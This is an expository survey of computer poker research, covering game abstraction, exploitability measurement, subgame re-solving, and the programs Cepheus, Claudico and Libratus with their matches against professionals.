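Some information sets can be merged without losing accuracy. In Leduc poker, suits do not affect who wins, so a player can play both kings the same way. The betting rules give the players 6 decision points in the first round and 30 in the second. If we distinguish all six cards, there are 6 possible private cards in the first round and 30 combinations of private and shared card in the second, for a total of $6 \times 6 + 30 \times 30 = 936$ information sets. If we record only ranks, those counts fall to 3 and 9, and the total falls to $6 \times 3 + 30 \times 9 = 288$. An equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the full one.

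Suits matter in hold'em only because five cards of one suit make a flush, so renaming the suits throughout a deal doesn't change the game. Treating hands that differ only by such a renaming as the same reduces the 1,326 possible hands before the flop to 169 types: 13 pairs, 78 combinations of two ranks in the same suit and 78 in different suits. There are only 24 ways to rename four suits, so this method can't shrink the game by more than a factor of 24.

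Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm automated the search for such symmetries. They tested their method on Rhode Island hold'em, in which each player has one private card and the dealer turns up two shared cards, one at a time. Its game tree has 3.1 billion nodes. Merging equivalent deals left 3.94 million information sets, few enough for a sequence-form linear program. Gilpin and Sandholm solved the game exactly in 2005, but Texas hold'em needed a far larger reduction.

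### Card buckets

To shrink the game further, a program has to merge hands that really are different. Researchers call the resulting groups buckets, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way.

Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker has to treat the jack and the queen alike. Player 2 then does best to bet either card a third of the time after a pass and call with either a third of the time after a bet. This guarantees at least breaking even on average, whereas equilibrium play in the full game wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. No other restricted strategy guarantees more, because player 1 can always pass and then call only with the king. If player 2 bets the low cards with probability $b$, player 1 loses an average of 1 chip with the jack, loses $b$ with the queen and wins $1 + b$ with the king, which adds up to zero.

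Hold'em programs sort hands into buckets using a numerical measure. One such measure is the chance of winning if no more betting takes place, averaged over the cards to come, but this average doesn't show how a hand may develop. One hand might have a 50% chance of winning whatever card comes next, while another is equally likely to become a certain winner or a certain loser. Both have an average strength of 0.5. If we square the strength before averaging, the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.5, so programs that use the squared measure can separate them.

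*Towards Approximately Optimal Poker* (2000) described initial experiments with abstraction for Texas hold'em. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, Billings, Burch and colleagues (2003) produced the first complete strategies for limit hold'em based on equilibrium calculations. They replaced a game of about $10^{18}$ states with several models of about $10^7$ states each and solved each model with a linear program, which typically took less than a day and up to two gigabytes of memory.

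Their models gave each player six or seven buckets per round. Each bucket but the last grouped hands of similar strength, and the last held weak hands with a good chance of improving, such as four cards to a flush. Most of the bluffs in the solutions came from this last bucket. The models contained no cards. When the dealer would turn up a card in the real game, the model moved at random from one pair of buckets, one for each player, to another, with probabilities that the researchers had estimated from real deals. With seven buckets per player, there were 49 pairs.

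Billings and colleagues also simplified the betting. Allowing three bets per player in a round instead of four made little difference, but allowing only two changed the strategies radically. Even with simplified betting, no single model could cover all four rounds. One model covered the first three and replaced the last with the average result over the 44 possible river cards. Other models started at the flop, so the researchers had to supply the probabilities of the hands each player might hold by then.

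The program PsOpti1 treated all hands as equally likely at the flop, whatever the earlier betting, while PsOpti2 took the probabilities from the model of the first three rounds. PsOpti2 should have been the better approximation, but PsOpti1 beat it by 90 mbb/hand. The researchers later found programming errors in PsOpti2 and suspected they had chosen some of its buckets badly.

PsOpti1 also played 7,030 hands against Gautam Rao, one of the most successful online players of the time. Rao was about 200 big blinds behind after 3,700 hands. His aggressive betting usually made people fold, but the program would call to the end with only a queen or jack high. He recovered after he began betting less aggressively and finished ahead by 48 mbb/hand. The result of a single hand typically varies by about six big blinds, so the standard error over a match of this length is around 70 mbb/hand, too large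 to tell who was better. Rao advised the researchers to add a model of the opponent, but most of the leading groups worked on solving larger abstractions instead.

CFR made abstractions with $10^{12}$ states practical, and programmers used the extra capacity more efficiently by giving up perfect recall. If a program has ten buckets in each of four rounds and keeps track of the bucket from every round, it must store strategies for 10,000 sequences of buckets by the river. A program that discards the earlier buckets can use the same memory for 10,000 different kinds of river hand. In *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues pointed out that without perfect recall, some algorithms are no longer well defined and others lose their theoretical guarantees.

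### Bet sizes and translation

No-limit hold'em needs a second kind of abstraction, because a player may have thousands of possible bet sizes. A typical abstraction keeps only a few, such as the size of the pot and all of the player's chips (all-in). When an opponent bets some other amount, the program has to translate it into one that its strategy covers.

In 2007 Gilpin and colleagues used a rule based on ratios. If a bet $b$ lies between a listed bet $a$ and a larger listed bet $c$, the program treats it as $a$ when $b/a$ is smaller than $c/b$, and otherwise as $c$. If the listed bets are 50 and 100 chips, for example, a bet of 70 counts as 50, because $70/50 = 1.40$ and $100/70 \approx 1.43$, while a bet of 71 counts as 100.

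An opponent who knows the rule can profit from it. Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the program folds half the time to a final bet of 100, so bluffing that amount with a hopeless hand gains nothing on average. A bluff of 71 also makes the program fold half the time but loses less when it fails, so it earns an average of $\tfrac12(100) - \tfrac12(71) = 14.5$ chips.

The rule in this example is a hard translation, which always translates a given bet the same way. A soft translation chooses between the two neighbouring bets at random, with probabilities that depend on how close they are. This removes the jump between 70 and 71, but the program still responds to a bet the opponent didn't make. Brown and Sandholm later showed how to compute a response to the actual bet during play, and used this approach in their program Libratus.

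### When a finer abstraction is worse

In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009), Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues tested the assumption that a more detailed abstraction produces a better strategy. They solved various abstractions of Leduc poker, which is small enough for exact calculation, and measured how much player 1's strategy would lose to a best response in the full game.

In the limit version, a game in which both players could tell only whether they held a king gave a strategy with an exploitability of 272 thousandths of a bet per hand. Letting both players also tell jacks from queens raised this to 360. The no-limit version produced similar reversals:

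| Bets available to both players in the abstraction | Exploitability in the full game (thousandths of a chip per hand) |
|---|---|
| All-in | 238 |
| Pot, all-in | 373 |
| Pot, twice the pot, all-in | 255 |
| Half the pot, pot, all-in | 185 |
| Half the pot, pot, twice the pot, all-in | 94 |

Waugh and colleagues explained the effect with a matrix game. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses one of four actions, and the entries are the row player's payoffs:

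| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player chooses B with probability $p$, their expected payoffs against the four columns are $7$, $2+8p$, $8-3p$ and $6p$. The highest expected payoff they can guarantee is $16/3$, or about 5.33, at $p = 8/9$.

Removing columns c and d leaves a smaller game in which every $p$ from 5/8 to 1 is an equilibrium strategy, including the correct 8/9. In the full game, the worst of these strategies guarantees 3.75. Restoring c makes the abstraction more accurate, but the only equilibrium is then $p = 6/11$, which guarantees just 3.27 in the full game. Column c gives the row player a reason to choose A more often, and the column player can't punish this without column d.

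Giving the row player more actions can also lower the payoff its strategy guarantees in the full game. If the row player has only B and the column player has only c, the row player plays B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If A is added, the row player switches to A because it earns 8 against c, but A guarantees 0 in the full game.

In Leduc poker, a finer abstraction could produce a more exploitable strategy even when the researchers chose the least exploitable equilibrium in each abstraction. The best equilibrium in the abstraction that separated jacks from queens had an exploitability of 358, compared with 272 for the coarser one. The choice of equilibrium still mattered in other abstractions. In one, the solver's equilibrium had an exploitability of 346, while the best had 233.

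More detail never makes the strategy worse if only the player's own side is abstracted and the opponent keeps the full game. The player is choosing the strategy with the best guarantee in the full game, and extra detail only adds strategies to choose from. Merging the jack and queen in Kuhn poker was an abstraction of this kind. But solving such a game requires storing the opponent's side in full, which a coarse abstraction is meant to avoid.

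### Measuring exploitability in limit hold'em

Researchers did not know whether these reversals also affected programs for full-sized poker. A conventional best-response calculation visits every state, and in limit hold'em that would take about ten years at three billion states per second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) cut this to about a day with four changes to the calculation.

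The first was to walk through public states instead of individual histories. At each public state, the calculation handles all of a player's possible hands together, up to 1,326, so it looks up the opponent's strategy once instead of once per hand. The researchers estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

The second change sped up the showdowns. Comparing every hand with every opposing hand takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ hands. If the hands are sorted by strength, a running total of the opponent's probabilities shows how often each hand wins, which takes about $n$ steps. The totals include impossible cases in which both players hold the same card, so the program subtracts the opposing hands that contain the player's first card and those that contain the second, then adds back the one that contains both, which it had subtracted twice. Showdowns became 7.7 times faster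 to evaluate, including the time to sort the hands.

Merging equivalent suits made the tree of public states 21.5 times smaller. The researchers also split the work into 24,570 separate parts, each beginning at the flop. Together, these took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. It ranged from 135 to 422 mbb/hand, compared with 750 for folding every hand and 1,163 for always calling. Rockhopper finished first among the programs in the main event and beat the University of Alberta's Hyperborean by only 3 mbb/hand, but at 300 mbb/hand it was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean. Competition results do not measure exploitability because most entrants do not look for their opponents' worst weaknesses.

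Larger abstractions generally helped in limit hold'em. With each of four methods for forming buckets, exploitability fell as the number of information sets grew. In Leduc poker, a larger abstraction sometimes produced a more exploitable strategy, but such reversals seem to be uncommon with the methods and sizes that limit programs used.

Solving an abstraction more accurately, however, could make the strategy worse in the full game. As the strategy approached equilibrium in the abstract game, its exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. This resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Deliberately distorting the payoffs could even help. Adding 7% to the winner's payoffs reduced the exploitability of one Alberta strategy from 235 to 227 mbb/hand. The researchers suggested that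 the change might mask some of the abstraction errors.

### Cepheus

The safe case from Leduc poker led to a large improvement. In 2012 the Alberta group used a method called CFR-BR to search the abstraction from its 2011 program for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in the full game. Exploitability fell from 106 to 37 mbb/hand with the same buckets, so much of the earlier program's weakness came from the choice of strategy rather than the limits of the abstraction.

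The group's next program, Cepheus, used no lossy abstraction. Its game had $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ information sets after merging equivalent suits, while the largest game previously solved with CFR had $3.8 \times 10^{10}$. Storing the regrets and the average strategy in the usual format would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling's team rounded the numbers to integers and arranged them so that they compressed by a factor of about 13. The final figure of 10.9 terabytes is also smaller because it excludes the average strategy.

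The data were still too large for main memory, so the team kept them on the hard disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. They divided the game into 110,565 parts, each covering one course of play up to the end of the flop betting. A computer loaded a part, updated it and wrote it back, and the disk traffic added only about 5% to the running time. An iteration of CFR+ took 61 minutes on average. After 1,579 iterations, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computing, the strategy from the last iteration had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/hand, or 0.000986 big blinds per hand. The team had also computed the average strategy but discarded it because it was more exploitable.

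Bowling and colleagues described the game as "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved when each player has a strategy that earns at least the value of the game from the start. The strategy need not make the best possible play after an opponent's mistake. "Essentially" means that a lifetime of play would be too short to distinguish the strategy from an exact solution with 95% confidence.

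They imagined an opponent who knows the whole strategy, never makes a mistake, and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so the threshold is

$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds per hand},$$

which they rounded to 1 mbb/hand. Against Cepheus, this opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds in expectation, with a standard deviation of 39,000, and would have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind.

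The calculation also showed that the value of the game to the dealer, with perfect play on both sides, is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand. Players had long disagreed about whether the dealer should ever open by calling instead of raising. Cepheus does so only 0.06% of the time. It also folds fewer hands than most people do when the dealer raises.

The team then matched Cepheus against its predecessors:

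| Program | Exploitability (mbb/hand) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Cepheus, a near-perfect opponent, won far less from these programs than a best response would, because it does not adapt to exploit its opponents. The 2009 program shows most clearly that the two measures can diverge. Its makers solved a very detailed abstraction in separate pieces, which improved its results in play but greatly increased its exploitability.

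People who played Cepheus online lost more heavily, at an average of 170 mbb/hand over 3.56 million hands. Many of them were casual players who left before finishing a 100-hand match. To estimate how well stronger players did, the team took everyone who had played at least 500 hands, ranked them by their results in half of their games, and measured their results in the other half. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/hand.

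### No-limit programs against a simple opponent

The same approach could not work for no-limit hold'em, where an exact best response could not be computed. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead looked for a lower bound on exploitability. Their method, local best response, plays real hands against a program while consulting the program's strategy. The method's average winnings give a lower bound because a true best response would win at least as much.

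After each of the program's actions, the method updates its range, the probability of each hand the program might hold. It then compares the available actions on the assumption that, unless the program folds at once, nobody will bet again. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the cost of calling, $f$ the probability that the program folds to a raise of $a$, and $w$ the chance of beating the hands that do not fold. The estimated value of the raise is

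$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\big].$$

Local best response often bets too early because it looks only one action ahead. Against a player who always calls, with stacks of 200 big blinds, a best response waits for all the shared cards before going all-in and wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response wins only 34 because it goes all-in as soon as it is ahead. When the researchers made it check and call through the first two rounds, it won 49.

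They tested four programs that had entered the annual competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. They also tested a program with no card abstraction that could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. The table gives local best response's winnings in mbb/hand. In the tests where local best response could bet, it did so only in the last two rounds.

| Program | Fold and call only | Pot and all-in bets added | 56 bet sizes |
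|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| No card abstraction | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand. All four competition programs could lose more than four times that much, although less than 24 mbb/hand separated the top three programs of 2016 in their matches against each other. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but was probably more exploitable.

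Most of the competition programs' losses came from pot-sized and all-in bets. Their abstractions almost always included these bets, so translation cannot explain the losses, and Lisý and Bowling put more of the blame on card abstraction. The program without card abstraction was instead vulnerable to bet sizes outside its four actions. An exact best response limited to those actions would win only 90 mbb/hand against it, but with other bet sizes even the simple local method won 2,403, or 1,981 when the program used soft translation. Distinguishing every card had left too little memory for distinguishing bet sizes, and the researchers concluded that no-limit hold'em needed a substantially different approach.

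### Choosing abstractions automatically

Later programs still use abstraction, usually for a part of the game that they solve during play. In *RL-CFR*, Li, Fang and Huang (2024) trained a neural network to choose up to three raise sizes for each public state, instead of using the same fractions of the pot everywhere. The network's reward is the value that CFR finds with the chosen bets minus the value it finds with a standard set. The program beat Slumbot by 84 mbb/hand and a similar program with fixed bet sizes by 64 mbb/hand. These results show that the choice of bet sizes matters in play, though winning matches is not evidence of low exploitability.

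*Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) abstracts cards using values from CFR itself instead of the usual measures of hand strength. Its method, WEVA, first runs a few iterations of CFR without abstraction and records each hand's value at every decision point. It then puts hands with similar values into the same bucket and solves the smaller game. This works because CFR ranks the hands accurately long before it finds a good strategy for playing them. After ten iterations, the ranking by value had a correlation above 0.996 with the ranking after 50,000.

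The recorded values also capture differences that hand strength does not. If three of the shared cards are hearts, a player with the ace of hearts and a small spade has a weak hand but knows that the opponent cannot have the highest flush. This makes the hand better for bluffing than others of the same strength.

In tests on the last betting round of no-limit hold'em with 200 buckets, 500 preliminary iterations cut exploitability by 24% compared with buckets based on the chance of winning, but ten iterations increased it by 7%. In a variant with two separate sets of shared cards, where no single ranking describes a hand, ten iterations reduced exploitability by 80%.

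Li and Huang's formula gives the added work of ten preliminary iterations as about 3% of the work of solving the hold'em endgame with 200 buckets, and that of 500 iterations as about 135%. WEVA does not require manually designed measures of hand strength or a neural network trained on billions of examples. It does not help with games too large for even one full iteration, such as the complete game of no-limit hold'em.

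## Re-solving during play and Libratus, 2013 to 2017

Most no-limit poker programs of the early 2010s looked up nearly every move in a strategy computed beforehand, so they had to group similar hands and round bet sizes throughout the game. Chess programs calculate during play, which works because an endgame has the same solution however the players reached it.

Researchers solved checkers, which has $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions, by splitting it into parts. Limit hold'em has fewer states, but nobody knew how to split a game with hidden information and still guarantee an equilibrium. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) gave the first method with this guarantee. Four years later, the program Libratus used a method developed from it to beat four professionals at no-limit hold'em.

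### Coin Toss

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game called Coin Toss to explain the difficulty. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees the result. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns 0.50 if it landed heads and loses 0.50 if tails. Otherwise, player 2 guesses how it landed. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 can also forfeit, but this is never a good idea because player 1 then wins 1.

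If player 2 guesses heads with probability $q$, letting player 2 guess earns player 1 an average of $1 - 2q$ with heads and $2q - 1$ with tails. At $q = 1/4$ these are 0.50 and −0.50, the same as the two sale prices, so player 1 averages zero whether he sells or lets player 2 guess. Player 2 can't do better, because player 1 can average zero by always selling. Any other value of $q$ lets player 1 average more than zero. If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 can sell with heads and let player 2 guess with tails, for an average of 0.75. If player 2 always guesses tails, player 1 can let player 2 guess with heads and sell with tails, for an average of 0.25.

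If the sale prices are swapped, so that player 1 loses 0.50 by selling on heads and earns 0.50 by selling on tails, player 2 should guess heads with probability 3/4. The guessing stage has the same coin, choices and payoffs as before, but player 1 now gives up a different sale payoff to reach it. A program that examined only the guessing stage could not determine which of the two strategies to use.

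### Subgames

In ordinary game theory, a subgame starts from a single history that all the players know. Poker has hardly any such subgames, because the hole cards stay hidden until the end. Poker researchers therefore start a subgame from a public state and include every history in that state and everything that can follow. After the turn card, for example, each player may hold any of 1,128 hands, and the subgame contains every pair of hands that share no card. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents an algorithm for both perfect- and imperfect-information games, points out that the two definitions agree in chess, where each public state contains one history.

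This definition never splits an information set, so a solver can at least represent a strategy for the subgame. Solving the subgame also requires the probability of each starting history, which depends on how the players acted earlier.

### Unsafe solving

Before play, the program computes a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game, usually by solving an abstraction. The obvious way to solve a subgame during play is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint up to that point. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each starting history, and the program solves the subgame as if chance had dealt the hands with those probabilities.

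Suppose that in the blueprint for Coin Toss, player 1 keeps the coin three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. A best response to player 2's blueprint earns an average of 0.50. When player 1 keeps the coin, it shows heads with probability

$$\frac{3/4}{3/4 + 1/2} = \frac35,$$

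so the solver tells player 2 always to guess heads. Player 1 can then sell every head and keep every tail, and average 0.75. The new strategy is a best response to the blueprint's player 1, but it is more exploitable than the strategy it replaced.

Re-solving can produce an exploitable strategy even when the blueprint is perfect. In rock-paper-scissors, if player 1 chooses uniformly at random, every reply earns player 2 zero on average. A solver that takes player 1's strategy as fixed may therefore return "always rock", which loses every round once player 1 switches to paper.

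Burch and colleagues measured how much unsafe solving weakens a strategy in Leduc poker. They computed an almost exact equilibrium, discarded its strategy for the second betting round and reconstructed that part by unsafe solving. Exploitability stayed near 0.08 chips per hand however long the solver ran.

### The re-solving gadget

Their own method drops the assumption about the opponent's past play. It adds a choice to the start of the subgame, and later authors call the result a gadget game. To find a new strategy for player 2, the program takes these steps:

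1. For each hand that player 1 might hold, compute the most that player 1 could earn in the subgame against player 2's old strategy.
2. Deal the starting histories in proportion to the probability that chance and player 2 allow them, leaving out player 1's own choices.
3. Let player 1 look at the hand and either take the amount from step 1 and stop, or enter the subgame.
4. Solve this game and keep only player 2's strategy.

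Player 2 can hold player 1 to the amounts from step 1 by repeating the old strategy, and player 1 can collect those amounts by stopping, so in equilibrium no hand earns player 1 more by entering than it earned before. Player 1 therefore has no new reason to steer towards the subgame, and player 2's complete strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. If both the old values and the new solution are approximate, exploitability can rise, but the possible increase shrinks as the approximation errors shrink.

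On Leduc poker, the error after safe re-solving fell towards zero as the solver ran longer. In another test, Burch and colleagues began with a coarse abstraction whose strategy lost 0.382 chips per hand to a best response. After 2,000 or more iterations, safe re-solving reduced this loss to between 0.23 and 0.29, whereas the loss with unsafe solving was 0.39. But against the original strategy, unsafe solving won about 0.004 chips per hand more than safe re-solving, because its assumption about the opponent was correct in that match.

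The gadget began as a way to save memory. A program can discard its strategy for a subgame because it can rebuild one from only player 1's value for each hand and player 2's range. Burch and colleagues' algorithm CFR-D discards strategies this way even while solving the game, and needs less than 16 gigabytes for limit hold'em, where a stored strategy would take over 200 terabytes. But it has to re-solve every subgame at each iteration, which made the computation too slow to carry out.

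### Maxmargin and reach solving

The gadget was meant to reproduce a strategy, so it does not necessarily improve one. In Coin Toss, the amounts from step 1 are 0 for heads and 0.50 for tails. The blueprint meets these limits, so the solver may return it unchanged, including its forfeits.

*Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games* (Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced maxmargin, a method for improving the strategy in a subgame as much as possible. A hand's margin is the amount by which the new strategy lowers player 1's best payoff with that hand, and maxmargin makes the smallest margin as large as it can. If player 1's best response reaches the subgame, exploitability falls at least in proportion to the smallest margin. In Coin Toss, player 2 guesses heads with probability 5/8, which gives both hands a margin of 1/4.

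This still doesn't account for the option to sell the coin. If player 1 keeps a coin that landed heads, they give up the 0.50 from selling it and earn 0 against the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm call the difference a gift. Player 2 can let player 1's payoff for keeping heads rise by up to 0.50 without giving player 1 a reason to keep the coin, which allows player 2 to defend better against tails. Their reach solving adds the gift to the amount player 1 may take in step 3. In poker, this lets a program guard less against hands that a sensible opponent would have folded, such as a seven and a two of different suits.

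The program must not use the same gift twice. Suppose a public coin toss decides which of two identical subgames follows. If the program re-solves only one, it can let player 1's payoff there rise by twice the gift, because player 1 gets there only half the time. If it would re-solve whichever one is reached, the two increases can average no more than the gift. The gift may also shrink when the program re-solves the part of the game that player 1 passed up. To be safe, Brown and Sandholm counted gifts only from passed-up actions that would have ended the game immediately.

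For the Coin Toss blueprint, the methods compare as follows. Since the game is worth zero, the last column is also player 2's exploitability.

| Player 2's strategy | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Re-solving, worst solution | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Re-solving, best solution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
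| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Reach solving with maxmargin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

Reach solving allows the equilibrium here but does not select it, because maximising the smaller margin still lowers player 1's payoff from heads more than necessary.

The best re-solving solution also beats maxmargin, which many researchers had believed to be strictly better. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) disproved that belief in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*. They found that gadget games typically have infinitely many equilibria, which are equally good in the gadget game but not in the full game. If player 1 prefers to stop with every hand, a solver has no reason to play well in a subgame that nobody enters. The full game has no such payoff for stopping, so player 1 may enter after all. Their remedy makes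 player 1 enter with a tiny probability, which is enough to rule out forfeiting in Coin Toss. In benchmark games, it reduced exploitability by more than half in the best case, with little extra computation.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

The amounts in step 1 come from a best response to the blueprint. If the blueprint is weak, these amounts are high, and the gadget constrains the new strategy only loosely. Brown and Sandholm replaced the amounts with estimates of what player 1 would earn if both sides played well.

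A poor strategy can still provide good estimates. In a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the flop betting, player 2 wins 37 mbb/hand in equilibrium. An abstraction 0.02% as large as the game gave an estimate of 35, although its strategy for player 1 lost 112 mbb/hand to a best response. When subgames are re-solved using estimates, the new strategy may be more exploitable than the blueprint. But if no estimate is off by more than $\Delta$, the maxmargin strategy is at most $2\Delta$ more exploitable than the least exploitable strategy that can be reached by changing only those subgames.

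They also allowed for errors in the estimates. Suppose player 1's estimated values for two hands are 1 and 10, and player 2 can change them to 1.01 and 0. A strict gadget rejects this change because the first value rises slightly. Treating each estimate as a random quantity lets the solver accept it.

The table gives exploitability in mbb/hand for the flop game and for a longer one that ends after the turn betting. The number of buckets is the size of the blueprint's card abstraction in the last round.

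| Method | Flop game, 2,000 buckets | Flop game, 30,000 buckets | Turn game, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 165 | 41 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 38 | 397 | 79 |
| Re-solving | 102 | 23 | 252 |
| Maxmargin | 78 | 20 | 234 |
| Reach solving with maxmargin | 72 | 19 | 234 |
| Reach solving with uncertain estimates | 39 | 10 | 73 |

Unsafe solving did very well in two of these games, but in the third, which had the best blueprint, it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. The strictly safe methods always helped, but much less than the methods that used estimates did.

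### Claudico and unlisted bets

Claudico, which Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, used unsafe solving only on the river, the last betting round. It played a precomputed strategy until then and solved the river during play with a linear program. From 24 April to 8 May 2015 it played 80,000 hands at a Pittsburgh casino against Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, all specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. It lost by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 bb/100.

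The organisers reduced the role of luck by dealing every hand twice. The human players formed pairs, and one player in each pair received the cards that Claudico held against the other. If one player wins 5,000 chips with aces against kings, and the partner loses 10,000 with kings against aces, the program has outplayed the pair by 5,000 chips.

Even so, the result was significant at the 90% level but not at the usual 95%, according to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015). Carnegie Mellon University called the match a statistical tie, but failing a 95% test does not make the two sides equal, and the professionals were probably better than Claudico.

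Polk told Ganzfried that he thought Claudico played best on the river. Some of its worst hands came from translating bet sizes that were not in its abstraction. In one, it folded an ace and a four before the flop after putting in over half of its 20,000 chips. A call would have been profitable if it won a quarter of the time, and against the opponent's pair of nines it would have won a third of the time. Claudico folded because it had rounded the opponent's raise down and was following a strategy for a pot in which it had put only about 7,000 chips.

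In another hand, a player raised by slightly less than the smallest raise on Claudico's list. Claudico's translation rule was random and had about a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, which it did here. Claudico later folded a strong hand after putting in three quarters of its chips. Ganzfried argued that a better translation rule would not fix this "off-tree problem", because any abstraction small enough to solve leaves wide gaps between bet sizes.

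### Nested solving

Re-solving can avoid translation. When the opponent makes an unlisted bet, the program builds the subgame that follows that exact bet. For each hand, the opponent's payoff for stopping is an estimate of what they could have earned with the best listed action. The solver therefore looks for a reply that makes the unlisted bet no better than the listed ones, whatever the opponent holds. The program adds the solution to its blueprint and does the same at the next unlisted bet, which is why Brown and Sandholm call it nested solving.

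Unsafe solving cannot start directly after the bet, because the blueprint does not specify how likely a player is to make that bet with each hand. It has to start one decision earlier and solve a larger subgame.

Brown and Sandholm tested this on the flop game with bets of half, three quarters and all of the pot. One player's strategy left out the three-quarter-pot bet, but the opponent could still make it. With the best available translation rule, that strategy's exploitability was 1,465 mbb/hand, almost twice what a player would lose by folding every hand. Nested unsafe solving reduced it to 148 mbb/hand, and nested reach solving to 119.

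### How Libratus worked

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built as the successor to Claudico, had three parts. All three used tables of regrets, strategies and values, and none used a neural network.

Libratus computed the first part, the blueprint, with Monte Carlo CFR, usually skipping actions with very negative regret, which made the algorithm about three times as fast. The abstraction merged no cards in the first two betting rounds. It sorted the 55 million situations in the third round into 2.5 million buckets, and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million. Libratus followed the blueprint only early in a hand. For the later rounds, it used the blueprint's estimates of what each hand was worth.

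The second part was nested solving, which took over at the third betting round, or earlier if no more betting was possible. It used CFR+ and treated every hand separately. It also changed all of Libratus's bet sizes by a random 0 to 8 percent in each hand, so opponents kept facing new sizes.

The third part repaired the blueprint overnight. In the first round, Libratus still rounded unlisted bets to nearby listed ones, and opponents could look for the largest gaps between listed sizes. After each day's play, the program ranked the first-round bet sizes its opponents had used by how common they were and how far they were from a listed size. It then computed replies to about three of them for the next day. The opponents' bets determined only which sizes the program chose. The new replies were approximate equilibrium strategies meant for any opponent, and Brown and Sandholm stress that the method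 does not model the opponents' weaknesses.

During play, Libratus did not have the strict guarantee of Burch and colleagues' gadget. It relied on estimates, and it used unsafe solving once per hand, when play first reached the third round. Unsafe solving worked well in practice at that point and needed less precomputed information.

Before the match, Brown and Sandholm tested versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer competition. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

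| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its rarest late-round actions | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Full nested solving | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint was therefore about as strong as the previous champion, and nearly all of the improvement came from solving during play.

### The 2017 match

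In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Kim, Les, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, again at the casino in Pittsburgh. The four shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and their shares of the rest depended on how well they did against the program. As in 2015, the organisers dealt each hand twice with the sides reversed, and both players began every hand with 200 big blinds.

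Libratus won by 1,766,250 chips, or 147 mbb/hand (14.7 bb/100), and finished ahead of all four players. Kim lost the least, 85,649 chips, and Les lost the most, 880,087. Brown and Sandholm give a significance of 99.98% ($p = 0.0002$) if the hands are treated as independent. The hands were not quite independent, since both sides adapted during the match.

That p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/hand. With the same variability per hand, the standard error over the 80,000 hands of the 2015 match would be about 49 mbb/hand. Claudico therefore lost by just under two standard errors, while Libratus won by nearly four. Most of the difference in significance came from Libratus's larger margin, and the rest from the 50% increase in hands.

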